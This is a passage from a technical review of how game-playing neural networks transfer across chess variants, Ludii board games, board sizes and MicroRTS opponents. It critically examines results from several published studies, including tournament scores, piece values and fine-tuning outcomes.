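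The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, which is also not much more often than random choice among realistic moves could achieve. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and the researchers note that about 12 of them are realistic choices. If those 12 included all of Stockfish's top ten, a random pick from them would be in the top ten about 83% of the time.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

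Mészáros and colleagues also tested how well the network played complete games. They held tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20, with 100 games between each pair of players. They also let the network play people and other programs on Lichess. Both tests covered standard chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces and pawns, while White wins by checkmate. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the opponents in that tournament were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a related engine that supports variants.

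| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament place out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

Small rates of illegal moves add up over a game. If a player makes 40 moves and errors are independent, a legal-move rate of 99.36% gives a 77% chance of finishing the game without trying an illegal move. At 95.96%, the chance is 19%.

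In Horde the network won 76 of its 500 tournament games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black alone, but its results table and the network's overall score imply 76 in total.) Mészáros and colleagues take the better results as Black as a sign that the network adapted to a new goal, having learned that capturing is useful. However, every program in the tournament won more games as Black than as White, and Black won 58% of all games. The network's better results as Black may therefore reflect an advantage for Black in Horde more than any adaptation.

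The two results for Chess960 seem to conflict. In the tournament, the network fell from third to fifth place, and its score dropped by 25 percentage points. On Lichess, its rating was 21 points higher in Chess960 than in standard chess, a difference well within the uncertainty of about 50 points on each rating.

The explanation is that ratings are relative. Elo, the usual rating system in chess, calculates a player's expected score from the difference between the two players' ratings, and Lichess uses a refinement of it. Suppose that unfamiliar positions weakened the network and its opponents by 200 points each. Its results against them, and therefore its rating, would stay the same. Against opponents who were not weakened, its rating would fall by 200. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is what happened, since people rely heavily on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while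 Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. In the tournament, the network's rating fell by 198 points relative to the players' average.

The Lichess figures are less reliable for other reasons too. Only 14% of the standard games were against people, compared with 57% of the Chess960 games, and the opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess but 2041 in Chess960. A player rated 1571 should score about 6% against an opponent rated 2041. The network scored 30%, so either its opponents varied widely in strength or its rating had not stabilized after 100 games.

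The tournament is better evidence of how well the network's evaluations carried over, because the network played the same programs in both games. It did worse in Chess960 even after the opening, since full-strength Stockfish had made the first ten moves for each side before those games began.

Mészáros and colleagues tested only their own transformer. A corresponding experiment for self-play networks would have Leela's ordinary chess network play Chess960 without further training, and would record its evaluations of positions as well as its results. Search would probably help Leela play better than the transformer did, as it helped in the consistency checks.

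### When the rules change the right answer

Chess960 leaves the value of every position unchanged, apart from details of castling. Other variants do change the value of positions. Tomašev and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks for such variants, and the differences between these networks measure how much an evaluation would have to change, but not how well a network trained on ordinary chess would perform under the new rules.

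Piece values provide a simple summary. For each variant, the researchers took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. They counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move had than the opponent, and predicted the result of the game from these differences alone:

g(s) = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅)

Here d₁ to d₅ are the differences, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The researchers chose the weights w that minimised the squared error, then divided them by the pawn's weight so that a pawn is always worth 1.

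| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawn-back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The other pieces move as before in all these variants. Their values fall in the last two rows mainly because they are measured in pawns, and the more mobile pawns are worth more. A player who gives up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn in value in ordinary chess (3.05 − 2 = 1.05), but gains a fifth of a pawn when pawns can move sideways (2 − 1.8 = 0.2). In that variant, an evaluation from ordinary chess would therefore rank the positions before and after the exchange in the wrong order, which leads to bad moves.

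Small differences in the table are less reliable. The estimated value of a rook drops by 0.61 without castling and by 0.87 when stalemate counts as a win, although neither rule change affects how a rook moves. Some of the drop may be real, but the estimates also depend on which positions arose in the games. The changes in the last two rows are much larger and affect every piece.

Draw rates also changed. Decisive games were most common in Torpedo and its milder version, in chess without castling, and in chess where stalemate counts as a win, at both one second and one minute per move. They were least common in Pawn-back and in the variant where pawns can only move one square at a time. A post in the forum thread *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article* quotes figures from the study for the stalemate rule. At one second per move, 13.94% of games were decisive, compared with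 11.80% in ordinary chess. At one minute, 2.9% were decisive, compared with 2.1%. The one-minute difference is 29 games against 21 in samples of 1,000, which could be chance.

The stalemate rule thus had little effect on average, but it completely changes the value of some positions. A player is stalemated if it is their turn and they have no legal move, but their king is not under attack. In ordinary chess this is a draw. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king on e7, and it is White's turn. Best play is:

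1. Kd5 Ke8 2. Kd6 Kd8 3. e7+ Ke8

Black's other replies let the pawn become a queen. White now has to abandon the pawn or protect it with 4. Ke6, which leaves Black with no legal move. In ordinary chess, both choices lead to a draw, so the starting position has an expected score of 50% under perfect play. If stalemate counts as a win, 4. Ke6 wins and the starting position is worth 100%. A network that evaluated ordinary chess perfectly would therefore be wrong by 50 percentage points under this rule.

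A search that applied the new rules could correct this error, because the stalemate is only seven half-moves away. But in a middlegame that may lead to such an ending 40 moves later, the search has to rely on the network's old evaluation of the ending as a draw. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's researchers, had expected the new rule to produce more wins than it did. From AlphaZero's games, he concluded that the defender can usually avoid these endings. A test on typical games could therefore miss the old network's worst errors and give it a good average score.

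In some openings, the change in value appears much earlier and is harder for a search to find. AlphaZero played from four fixed openings under most of the rule sets. One of them, the Chigorin Defence, is a slightly inferior but playable choice for Black in ordinary chess. When pawns could move sideways, AlphaZero won every game as White from this opening, in a small sample played at one minute per move. White's advantage came from long-term strategy, not a short sequence of forcing moves, so a search guided by an ordinary chess network would probably not find it in time.

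A single correction for each variant would not be enough to adjust an old network's values, because the size of the correction depends on the position. Chess without castling favours White more than ordinary chess does on average, but AlphaZero's results from the Dutch Defence did not follow that pattern. White did do better in that opening under Torpedo rules and when stalemate was a win. Adjusting the values therefore requires results from many kinds of position in the new game.

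The policy networks differed too. In the variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, the retrained network gave four quiet opening pawn moves a combined probability of 60%, compared with 13% from the network for ordinary chess. Tomašev and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between networks over the first 20 half-moves. From ordinary chess to the stalemate variant it was 2.59, so openings typical of the first network were about 13 times less likely under the second, as a geometric average. For sideways pawn moves, the divergence was 24.23, or a factor of about 33 billion. The researchers did not train a second network on ordinary chess for comparison, so some of the smaller divergence may reflect normal variation between training runs. The larger one suggests that a search in the sideways variant using the old policy network would start by focusing heavily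 on the wrong moves, even if someone had corrected the values.

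## Moving networks between board games in Ludii

Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network for each chess variant. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) instead copied trained policy and value networks from one board game into another and had them play the second game. They tested 246 combinations of source and target games.

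Researchers tried to reuse evaluations across games before AlphaZero, and Soemers and colleagues describe two attempts from 2007. Kuhlmann and Stone's program looked for certain relations between two games and transferred a learned value function according to the relation it found. Banerjee and Stone based the transfer on features of the game tree's shape, which exist in every game. *Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing*, by Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone, also describes a program that generates a smaller version of the target game and extracts the board's symmetries. Because these methods transferred value functions, they had to match only positions between games. Transferring a policy network also requires matching moves.

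### Networks that fit any board

Many game-playing networks end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every combination of input point and output. A layer that turns 18 maps of a 9 × 9 board into probabilities for 81 moves needs 18 × 81 × 81 = 118,098 weights. The equivalent layer for a 19 × 19 board needs 2,345,778, and the weights learned on the smaller board do not determine them.

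A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every point. If s_i(x) is the number at point x of input map i, output map k has the value

h_k(x) = b_k + Σ Θ(k, i, δ) · s_i(x + δ)

where b_k is a constant, and the sum runs over all input maps i and the nine offsets δ in a 3 × 3 square. The weights Θ do not depend on x. A layer from 18 maps to 18 maps therefore has 18 × 18 × 9 = 2,916 of them on any board.

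Soemers and colleagues used fully convolutional networks from Polygames, the system with which Cazenave and colleagues moved a Hex network to a larger board. In these networks, the policy output is also a set of maps, one for each kind of move. The value output has to be a single number, so the network first applies global pooling, which reduces each map to figures such as its maximum and average. Soemers and colleagues' networks for Gomoku, or five in a row, had 180,472 weights on every board from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19. This flexibility did not appear to reduce playing strength, as fully convolutional networks with global pooling were among the strongest in most games in a separate comparison of architectures.

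A network can run on a larger board than it was trained on and still misjudge positions there. Suppose a feature map is 1 at the four points of a threat and 0 elsewhere. Its maximum is 1 on any board, but its average falls from 4/81 ≈ 0.049 on a 9 × 9 board to 4/361 ≈ 0.011 on a 19 × 19 board. A value output that relies on averages may therefore give the same threat less weight on the larger board. Distance is also a difficulty. Each layer passes information one point further, so the networks' ten blocks of six layers were enough to reach across a 19 × 19 board, but training on a 7 × 7 board provides no examples of how points more than six rows or columns apart relate.

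### Matching inputs and moves

Convolutions solve the problem of board size, but two games can also have different pieces and kinds of move. Ludii is a general game system, a program that runs any game written in its description language, so all its games are described in the same terms. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) explains that boards and pieces are basic concepts in this language. The older language used in the 2007 studies builds them from low-level logic separately for each game. A single function can therefore turn any Ludii position into input maps, called channels. Ludii had over 500 games in 2021, and *Deep RL in Ludii (general game playing)* (Soemers) gives a figure of about 1,400.

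Squava and Dai Hasami Shogi show how the matching works. In Squava, players place pieces on a 5 × 5 board; four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. In Dai Hasami Shogi, players move and capture pieces on a 9 × 9 board, and five in a row wins.

| Channels | Squava | Dai Hasami Shogi |
|---|---|---|
| Input: each player's pieces | 2 | 2 |
| Input: whose turn it is | 2 | 2 |
| Input: which points are on the board | 1 | 1 |
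| Input: start and end of the last two moves | 4 | 4 |
| Input: whether the players have swapped sides | 1 | 0 |
| Output: passing and swapping | 2 | 2 |
| Output: all other moves | 1 | 49 |

To move a network from Squava to Dai Hasami Shogi, the program copies the first-layer weights for the nine input channels that both games have. It drops the weights for the swap channel, which has the same effect as keeping them and setting that input to zero. Dai Hasami Shogi has 49 channels for ordinary moves because Ludii sorts these moves into seven categories by rows travelled and seven by columns travelled. The program copies the weights of Squava's one placement channel to all 49, so if two pieces can reach the same point, both moves get the same probability and the policy network gives no guidance on which piece to use.

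In the other direction, nine input channels match again, but the network has no trained weights for Squava's swap channel. The program sets the weights for that channel to zero for zero-shot play and to random values for fine-tuning. Placements in Squava use the output channel for moves that start and end at the same point. Games with moving pieces hardly ever use that channel, so its weights are almost untrained, and the policy network gives the search in Squava little useful guidance.

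Without fine-tuning, the Squava network scored 0% in Dai Hasami Shogi against a network trained on that game, and the Dai Hasami Shogi network scored 0.67% in Squava. Channel matching compares only what the channels record, not the games' rules. Three in a row loses in Squava, so the Squava network could also rate it as a loss in Dai Hasami Shogi, where it is progress towards a win.

If the games have several types of piece, the program also has to match the pieces. It first looks for pieces with the same name. If it finds none, it compares the trees that describe the pieces' rules by counting the edits needed to turn one into another. Shogi has 14 piece types and Minishogi, its 5 × 5 version, has 10. The types that Minishogi lacks can take their weights from the most similar Minishogi pieces.

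The extended, peer-reviewed version of this work, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (2023), presents the method as a simple baseline. In a short summary under the same title, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) stress that they wrote the matching rules for Ludii as a whole, not for particular pairs of games. Some failures may therefore come from crude matching, and matching two games by hand might work better.

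### Results by type of change

Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors and 80 processor cores. In each test, a network trained on one game (the source) played 300 games of another (the target) against a network trained on the target. Both used 800 simulations per move. The researchers then fine-tuned the transferred network for another 20 hours and repeated the match. A score of 50% means the two networks were equally strong. Draws apparently count as half a win, since some scores work out to a number of wins ending in a half.

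The tests covered 75 pairs of variants from nine games, in both directions, and 96 transfers between different games. The averages below come from the researchers' tables and leave out 14 transfers between variants that fit none of the categories.

| Change | Tests | Zero-shot score | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger board | 54 | 50% | 77% |
| Larger to smaller board | 54 | 15% | 52% |
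| Square to hexagonal board, or the reverse | 18 | 0.3% | 62% |
| Hex to misère Hex, or the reverse | 10 | 0% | 56% |
| Between six line-completion games | 30 | 3% | 58% |
| Between four shogi games | 12 | 27% | 57% |
| Broken Line to line-completion games | 24 | 3% | 57% |
| Diagonal Hex to Hex | 30 | 3% | 41% |

With 300 games, a score within about six percentage points of 50% could be due to chance. Each baseline was a single network, so differences between training runs add uncertainty.

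Networks moved to a larger board beat the network trained on that board in 25 of 54 tests. The 11 × 11 Hex network won every game on both the 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 boards. No network moved to a smaller board scored above 50%. The highest score was 47.67%, by a Yavalath network moved from a board with sides of eight cells to one with sides of seven. Yavalath is played on a hexagonal board, and a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three.

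Networks transferred much less well when the board shape changed. In Breakthrough, no zero-shot score between square and hexagonal boards was above 2.67%. The way Ludii lays out hexagonal boards may explain part of this. It gives every distinct horizontal position its own column, so a hexagonal Yavalath board nine cells across becomes a 9 × 17 grid. Neighbours in the same row are then two columns apart, so a 3 × 3 filter covers only four of a cell's six neighbours, whereas on a square board it covers all eight surrounding cells.

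Misère Hex reverses the aim of Hex, so the player who connects their two sides loses. All ten zero-shot scores between the two games were 0%. Near the end of a game, an accurate Hex value has almost exactly the wrong sign for misère Hex. A value of v = 0.9 means an expected score of 95% in Hex, but the expected score from the same position in misère Hex might be 5%. After fine-tuning, however, the network from 11 × 11 Hex scored 98.33% in misère Hex on the same board. Its earlier layers may detect connections, which matter in both games, and fine-tuning may correct how the outputs use them. In the reverse direction, the score after fine-tuning was only 45.33%.

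In transfers between different games, 79 of the 96 zero-shot scores were below 5%. The most striking exception was the Minishogi network's 97% in full shogi. The two games have similar rules and most of the same pieces, so some skill could plausibly carry over.

### How strong were the opponents?

Soemers and colleagues conclude that zero-shot transfer can be highly successful, especially from smaller games to larger ones. But a transferred network's score also depends on how good its opponent was. All networks trained for 20 hours, and the large-board networks completed fewer epochs (each 256 batches of 128 positions) in that time. The researchers attribute this to the network taking longer to evaluate a position on a larger board, Ludii taking longer to apply the rules, and games often lasting more turns. In every small-to-large test, the transferred network had completed at least as many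 epochs as its opponent.

Larger boards also need more training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance rises exponentially with board size. Twenty hours of training therefore improves a network much less on a 19 × 19 board than on a 7 × 7 one.

The results suggest that some of the large-board networks were weak opponents. Each pair of networks played on both boards. If both had learned their own boards well, each should have won on the board it was trained on, and this happened in 29 of the 54 pairs. In the other 25, the small-board network won on both boards. For example, the 9 × 9 Hex network beat the 13 × 13 network in every game on the 13 × 13 board and in 99% of games on the 9 × 9 board. The 13 × 13 network seems to have been weak in general, so its defeat is little evidence of how well the 9 × 9 network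 could play on the larger board.

The 97% in shogi has the same problem. Hasami Shogi uses a 9 × 9 board, but each player has only one type of piece. When a network trained on it is transferred to shogi, the matching rules give all 14 of a player's piece types the same input weights, so the network cannot distinguish a king from a pawn. It still scored 52.67% against the network trained on shogi. The search uses the rules of shogi and can find some good moves without help from a network, but the shogi-trained network had probably learned very little if it did no better than this. The Minishogi network was clearly stronger than that opponent, but its score does not show that it played shogi well or evaluated positions accurately.

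Fine-tuning in shogi gives further reason for doubt. The Hasami Shogi network reached 89%, slightly more than the Minishogi network's 87%. In a repeat of the test with networks of equal width, the Hasami Shogi network scored 67%, the Minishogi network 65% and the network from Kyoto Shogi (another small variant) 63%. If knowledge of shogi's pieces had caused the improvement, Minishogi should have been the best source. The fine-tuned networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20, which may explain much of the gain here and in the other fine-tuning results. The experiments did not include a baseline trained for 40 hours in the target game.

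Weak opponents could also explain many of the better results between different games. Of the 17 zero-shot scores of 5% or higher, 13 came from only three target games: shogi, 19 × 19 Hex and Connect6, a line-completion game on a 19 × 19 board. In their study of Ludii and Polygames, Soemers and colleagues had trained networks on 15 games for 20 hours each and played them against a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 20 times as many simulations. The Connect6 network won 76% of its games, while ten of the other networks won more than 95%.

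However, extra training does not explain everything. Yavalath networks trained on a board with sides of four cells scored 30%, 15%, 8% and 4% on boards with sides of five, six, seven and eight. In Gomoku, the network trained on a 9 × 9 board scored 44% on a 13 × 13 board, 32% on 15 × 15 and 19% on 19 × 19. The networks' advantage in training should have grown with the size of the target board, but their scores fell. This is good evidence that their play became worse relative to what training on the target board could achieve.

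A fair test of what carries over would give both networks the same number of updates, or train the large-board network until it stopped improving. But the original comparison is the relevant one for someone with only 20 hours of computing time. In Hex, 20 hours of training on a 9 × 9 board produced a better 19 × 19 player than the same time on a 19 × 19 board.

### Diagonal Hex and the effect of draws

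In Diagonal Hex, two cells connect if they do not touch but an edge of the grid runs from a corner of one to a corner of the other. Hex players call this pattern a bridge. It is valuable in Hex too, because the two cells share two neighbours, and if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other. But touching cells, which connect in Hex, do not connect in Diagonal Hex.

Without fine-tuning, the Diagonal Hex networks scored 0% on every Hex board except the 19 × 19 one. After fine-tuning, many still scored far below 50%, which is negative transfer. The researchers also ran a second set of tests in which they adjusted the width of the transferred networks to match their opponents. Hex and Diagonal Hex networks already had the same width, so for these games the second set effectively repeats the first. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning from both sets.

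| Diagonal Hex board | Hex 11 × 11 | Hex 13 × 13 | Hex 19 × 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 15%, 56% | 99%, 100% | 80%, 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 19%, 42% | 100%, 99% | 71%, 67% |
| 11 × 11 | 6%, 42% | 97%, 87% | 41%, 12% |
| 13 × 13 | 5%, 8% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 57% |
| 19 × 19 | 29%, 28% | 0%, 0% | 45%, 11% |

The scores of 15% and 56% in the first row come from the same source and target, so a single fine-tuning run can be very misleading. But some failures were consistent. Across all six Hex targets, which included 7 × 7, 9 × 9 and misère boards, eight of the 30 combinations scored below 30% both times, all with networks from Diagonal Hex boards of 11 × 11 or larger. The two scores of 0% on the 13 × 13 board are especially bad because the baseline there was weak enough to lose to every network fine-tuned from another Hex variant.

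Soemers and colleagues suggest two causes, the different connection rule and a difference in how often games are drawn. Ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex. To see why this matters, let d be the probability of a draw from some position, and p the probability that the player to move wins if the game is not drawn. The value network learns to predict the average result:

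v = (1 − d)(2p − 1)

Suppose a player wins 90% of the decisive games from a position, so p is 0.9. If 90% of all games from the position are drawn, v is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, an expected score of 54%. In a game without draws, such as Hex, the same advantage should give v = 0.8, an expected score of 90%. A value network trained on games with so many draws would give values much too close to zero after the move to Hex.

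These small values also affect the search. Suppose a good move leads to v = 0.08 and a bad one to v = −0.08. The difference is 0.16 when it should be 1.6. The exploration term in the search rule stays the same size, so the search depends more on the policy network.

Draws can reduce how much a network learns before it is transferred. If 90% of results are 0, a network that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 0.1, so learning to recognise who is ahead can reduce the error by at most 0.1. In a game without draws, always predicting 0 gives an error of 1, so learning can reduce it by up to 1. Larger source boards with many ties could therefore have produced networks with little useful information about winning.

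This explanation is untested. Soemers and colleagues do not report draw rates for the separate Diagonal Hex boards, or the values the networks give to Hex positions. If draws are the cause, those values should cluster around zero before fine-tuning. Resetting the output layers would help if the problem were only in those layers. The researchers tried this for transfers between variants of the same game, where it made little difference overall, but they do not report it for transfers from Diagonal Hex to Hex.

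### Graph networks

A graph network can also work on boards of any size. It treats the board as a set of nodes joined by edges, and each layer updates every node from its neighbours, using the same weights for all nodes. In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) used one node for each cell and joined cells that touch horizontally or vertically. They added a node connected to all the others so that information could cross the board quickly. During search, the program also ran the network on random parts of the board and combined the resulting move probabilities with those from the whole board.

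The researchers trained this network on small boards and played it, without fine-tuning, against AlphaZero-style convolutional networks trained on the test board.

| Game | Training boards and time | Test board | Opponent's training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, 3 days | 16 × 16 | 30 days | 54% |
| Othello | same network | 20 × 20 | about 30 days | 84% |
| Gomoku | 5 × 5 to 9 × 9, 2.5 days | 17 × 17 | 25 days | 100% |
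| Gomoku | same network | 19 × 19 | about 25 days | 100% |
| Go | up to 9 × 9, 3 days | 9 × 9 | 20 days | 68% |
| Go | same network | 15 × 15 | 10 days | 77.5% |

The opponents had several times as much training time here, so the comparison avoids one weakness of the Ludii experiments. But they were not strong versions of AlphaZero. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv gave them a shallower convolutional network to save computation, and they note that the opponent for 19 × 19 Gomoku played badly in every test. The 16 × 16 Othello result is more informative because that opponent was reasonably good. After 28 days, the opponent won about 80% of its games against a simple handwritten program, and the graph network also won about 80% when it used only the whole board.

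Another comparison uses the same type of network for both training methods. After three days of training directly on a 16 × 16 Othello board, the graph network scored 32% against the handwritten program, compared with 85% after three days of training on small boards. In Gomoku on a 17 × 17 board, the scores were 34% and 80%. As in Ludii, training time was equal but the number of games was not, so these results support training on small boards as efficient but do not measure how much accuracy the network loses when moved to a larger board.

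To test what kind of knowledge carries over, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also trained a convolutional network on a small board and applied it to every small section of the large one. Against the convolutional opponents, it scored 74% in 17 × 17 Gomoku but only 10% in 16 × 16 Othello. A line of five in Gomoku fits inside a small section, but one move in Othello can turn over pieces across the whole board. Networks are therefore likely to transfer better between board sizes in games where local patterns decide the result.

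Chess is harder to fit into this design because a move joins two squares. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, represented each possible move as an edge between its start and end squares. Their program, AlphaGateau, calculates the policy from the edges and the value from the squares. The 8 × 8 board has 1,858 edges and the 5 × 5 board has 455, but the network uses the same weights for all of them. Each edge also records whether the move is legal and which pieces could make it, so the network doesn't have to learn the rules of movement from experience.

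Rigaux and Kashima trained a network on 5 × 5 chess for just over two days and measured its strength on the normal board. Their Elo ratings are relative to a pool of their own networks, whose average is set at 1000, so they cannot be compared with people's ratings.

| Network | Training on 8 × 8 | Elo on 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGateau, after 5 × 5 training | none | 807 ± 46 |
| Same network, fine-tuned | a couple of iterations | 1181 ± 50 |
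| Same network, fine-tuned | 100 iterations | 1876 ± 47 |
| Smaller AlphaGateau, trained only on 8 × 8 | 500 iterations | 2105 ± 42 |
| Small AlphaZero-style network | 500 iterations | 667 ± 38 |

The network that had never trained on an 8 × 8 position rated 140 points above the small AlphaZero-style network, an expected score of about 69%. That opponent had only five residual blocks, and the researchers had put little effort into tuning it. The rapid gain in the first few iterations of fine-tuning suggests that the network had learned something useful from the 5 × 5 training. After 100 iterations, however, it was only about as strong as the smaller AlphaGateau had been after 100 iterations on the 8 × 8 board alone. Rigaux and Kashima trained each network once and did not train the larger one from scratch on 8 × 8, so the lasting benefit of starting on the small board is unknown. As a next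 step, they suggest joint training on chess and shogi, much as AlphaViT does with other board games.

In a sample game from the chess study, played on the 8 × 8 board, the 5 × 5 network seemed to undervalue a knight. Rigaux and Kashima suggest that knights are worth less on the small board because they have less room. On an empty board, a knight can reach an average of 3.8 squares on 5 × 5 and 5.3 on 8 × 8, which fits their explanation. But a bishop's average rises more, from 4.8 to 8.8, so by this count a 5 × 5 network should overvalue knights relative to bishops. One game cannot settle the question, but comparing the network's values on both boards for positions that differ only in having a knight or a bishop would test it directly.

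## New maps and opponents in MicroRTS and Lux

In a real-time strategy game, both sides act at the same time and command many units, which gather resources, construct buildings and fight. MicroRTS is a small game of this type that researchers use as a testbed. Workers harvest resources on a grid and build bases, which produce more workers, and barracks, which produce combat units. Light units usually beat ranged units, ranged units beat heavy ones, and heavy units beat light ones. A program must give orders to all its units at every step, and has 100 milliseconds to do so in the MicroRTS competition.

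Researchers have tested trained agents against new opponents or on new maps in MicroRTS and two related games, Lux and Generals.io. These agents have policy and value networks, but they learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of AlphaZero's method. PPO uses the value network during training to judge each action. If an action earns reward r and changes the position from s to s′, the program calculates

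δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number no greater than 1, gives later rewards less weight. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the value network predicted, so training makes it more probable. In practice, the program combines δ over many steps.

After training, the policy network chooses actions without search, and the value network is not used. Win rates in these games therefore measure the policy and any software around it. None of the five studies of these agents checked the value network's predictions against results.

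### Values that include progress

A game of MicroRTS can last hundreds or thousands of steps, so the final result gives an agent little information about which actions helped. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, therefore added shaped rewards, or points for progress:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning or losing the game | +10 or −10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Harvesting a resource, producing a worker or making an attack | +1 each |
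| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

The value network learned to predict the total of all these rewards, with γ = 0.99. To see why this total is not a win probability, suppose an agent is certain to win in 300 steps and will start one combat unit in ten steps. Ignoring other rewards, the value of its position is

10 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 4 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.49 + 3.62 = 4.11

If the agent is instead certain to lose in 300 steps but will start building two combat units ten steps from now, the value is −0.49 + 7.24 = 6.75. So a perfectly accurate value network would rate the lost position above the won one.

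Huang and colleagues also found that training runs with almost equal shaped rewards often had very different win-loss records. One version of their agent earned much more shaped reward than another by harvesting more and building more barracks and combat units, but the two won about as often.

Removing the progress points alone would not turn the value into a win probability, because γ also discounts later rewards. With a reward of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a certain win 300 steps away has a value of 0.049. The formula (1 + v)/2 would convert this to an expected score of 52%.

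*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, an agent with three value outputs. They predict shaped rewards, the win or loss, and the difference in cost between the two sides' units. Training calculates an advantage (the combined δ) for each output and adds the three using weights that shift from mainly progress at the start to the result alone by the end. The win-loss output is the closest of the three to a win forecast, although discounting can pull it towards zero.

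Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used a form of shaping that can be undone. They assign each position a potential φ(s), which is higher when the player has more land, troops and castles than the opponent, and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each action. Over a whole game, these additions cancel except at the two ends. If the potential is 0 once the game is over, then

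V_shaped(s) = V_result(s) − φ(s)

so adding φ(s) to the shaped value gives back the value based on the result alone. For example, a player with a result value of 0.6 and a potential of 0.3 has a shaped value of only 0.3. The better the player's material position, the more the shaped value understates it.

### Opponents missing from training

Huang and colleagues trained their best agent against four scripted bots, leaving self-play for later work. It trained on one 16 × 16 map, always starting from the same corner, and won 91% of its games there against 13 bots, including the four from training. That average hides a weakness. The agent struggled most against Droplet, a bot that combines scripts with search. Droplet usually destroyed the agent's first barracks, which other bots seldom did, and the agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources. When the agent managed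 to protect its first barracks, it usually won.

Goodfriend first trained an agent by self-play against the current network and earlier versions of it. This agent also won 91% of its games against the same set of bots, but only 20% against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 competition. He then trained it further, with half of the games against CoacAI and, later, Mayari, the 2021 winner. Its win rate rose to 98% overall and about 90% against each of those two. Because the agent had now trained against both bots, its results against them no longer showed how well it played unfamiliar opponents.

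In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) kept six opponents out of training. Their baseline, the flat agent, is an ordinary policy network. About 71% of its training data came from games against scripted bots. The rest came from games against a league, a pool of frozen opponents like the one used for StarCraft II. This league contained earlier versions of the agent and a network from the Gym-µRTS study. The researchers compared the flat agent with one that also takes strategic commands. Each agent played 100 games against each opponent on one of the training maps.

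| Opponent, strongest first | In training | Flat agent | Agent with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | no | 1% | 34% |
| TMA | yes | 100% | 95% |
| Gym-µRTS network | yes | 61% | 93% |
| ObiBotKenobi | no | 55% | 97% |
| Mayari | yes | 100% | 98% |
| CoacAI | yes | 98% | 100% |
| Droplet | no | 96% | 96% |
| Aggrobot | no | 99% | 97% |

The percentages leave out draws, which were rare. Both agents also won at least 97% of their games against four simple scripts that attack early, two of which were held out.

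The flat agent easily beat four of the six unfamiliar opponents and did badly only against the two strongest, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its results. Strength alone does not explain them either, because the agent won every game against TMA, the 2024 competition winner. Leenders and colleagues estimated the bots' strengths from games between them, and by those ratings TMA has about a 62% chance of beating ObiBotKenobi on the test map.

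The recordings suggest that the flat agent found a plan that worked against TMA in particular. In 99 of the 100 games, its workers attacked early and destroyed TMA's barracks and then its base. The same early attack lost 98 of 100 games to RAISocketAI. The 100 games against TMA contained only six different sequences of play, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 varied games.

These results limit how accurate any value network could be for this agent. All the games began from the same position, and the network receives the position but not the opponent's name. The flat agent scored 100% against TMA and, counting the one draw as half a win, 1.5% against RAISocketAI. Any single estimate of its score from the starting position must therefore be wrong by at least 49 percentage points for one of the two opponents.

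### Training with commands

The other agent's policy network receives four commands, which cover the economy, the types of combat unit, the army's position and the use of workers. The 16 possible commands form 192 combinations. Training rewards the agent for winning and also requires it to carry out each command about 80% of the time. A separate program, the strategist, chooses the commands. It records how often each combination wins against each type of training opponent, and treats an unfamiliar opponent as a mixture of the types it resembles. These records are closer to win probabilities than the value network's shaped predictions, but Leenders and colleagues did not test the records' accuracy. Their results measure the policy network and strategist together.

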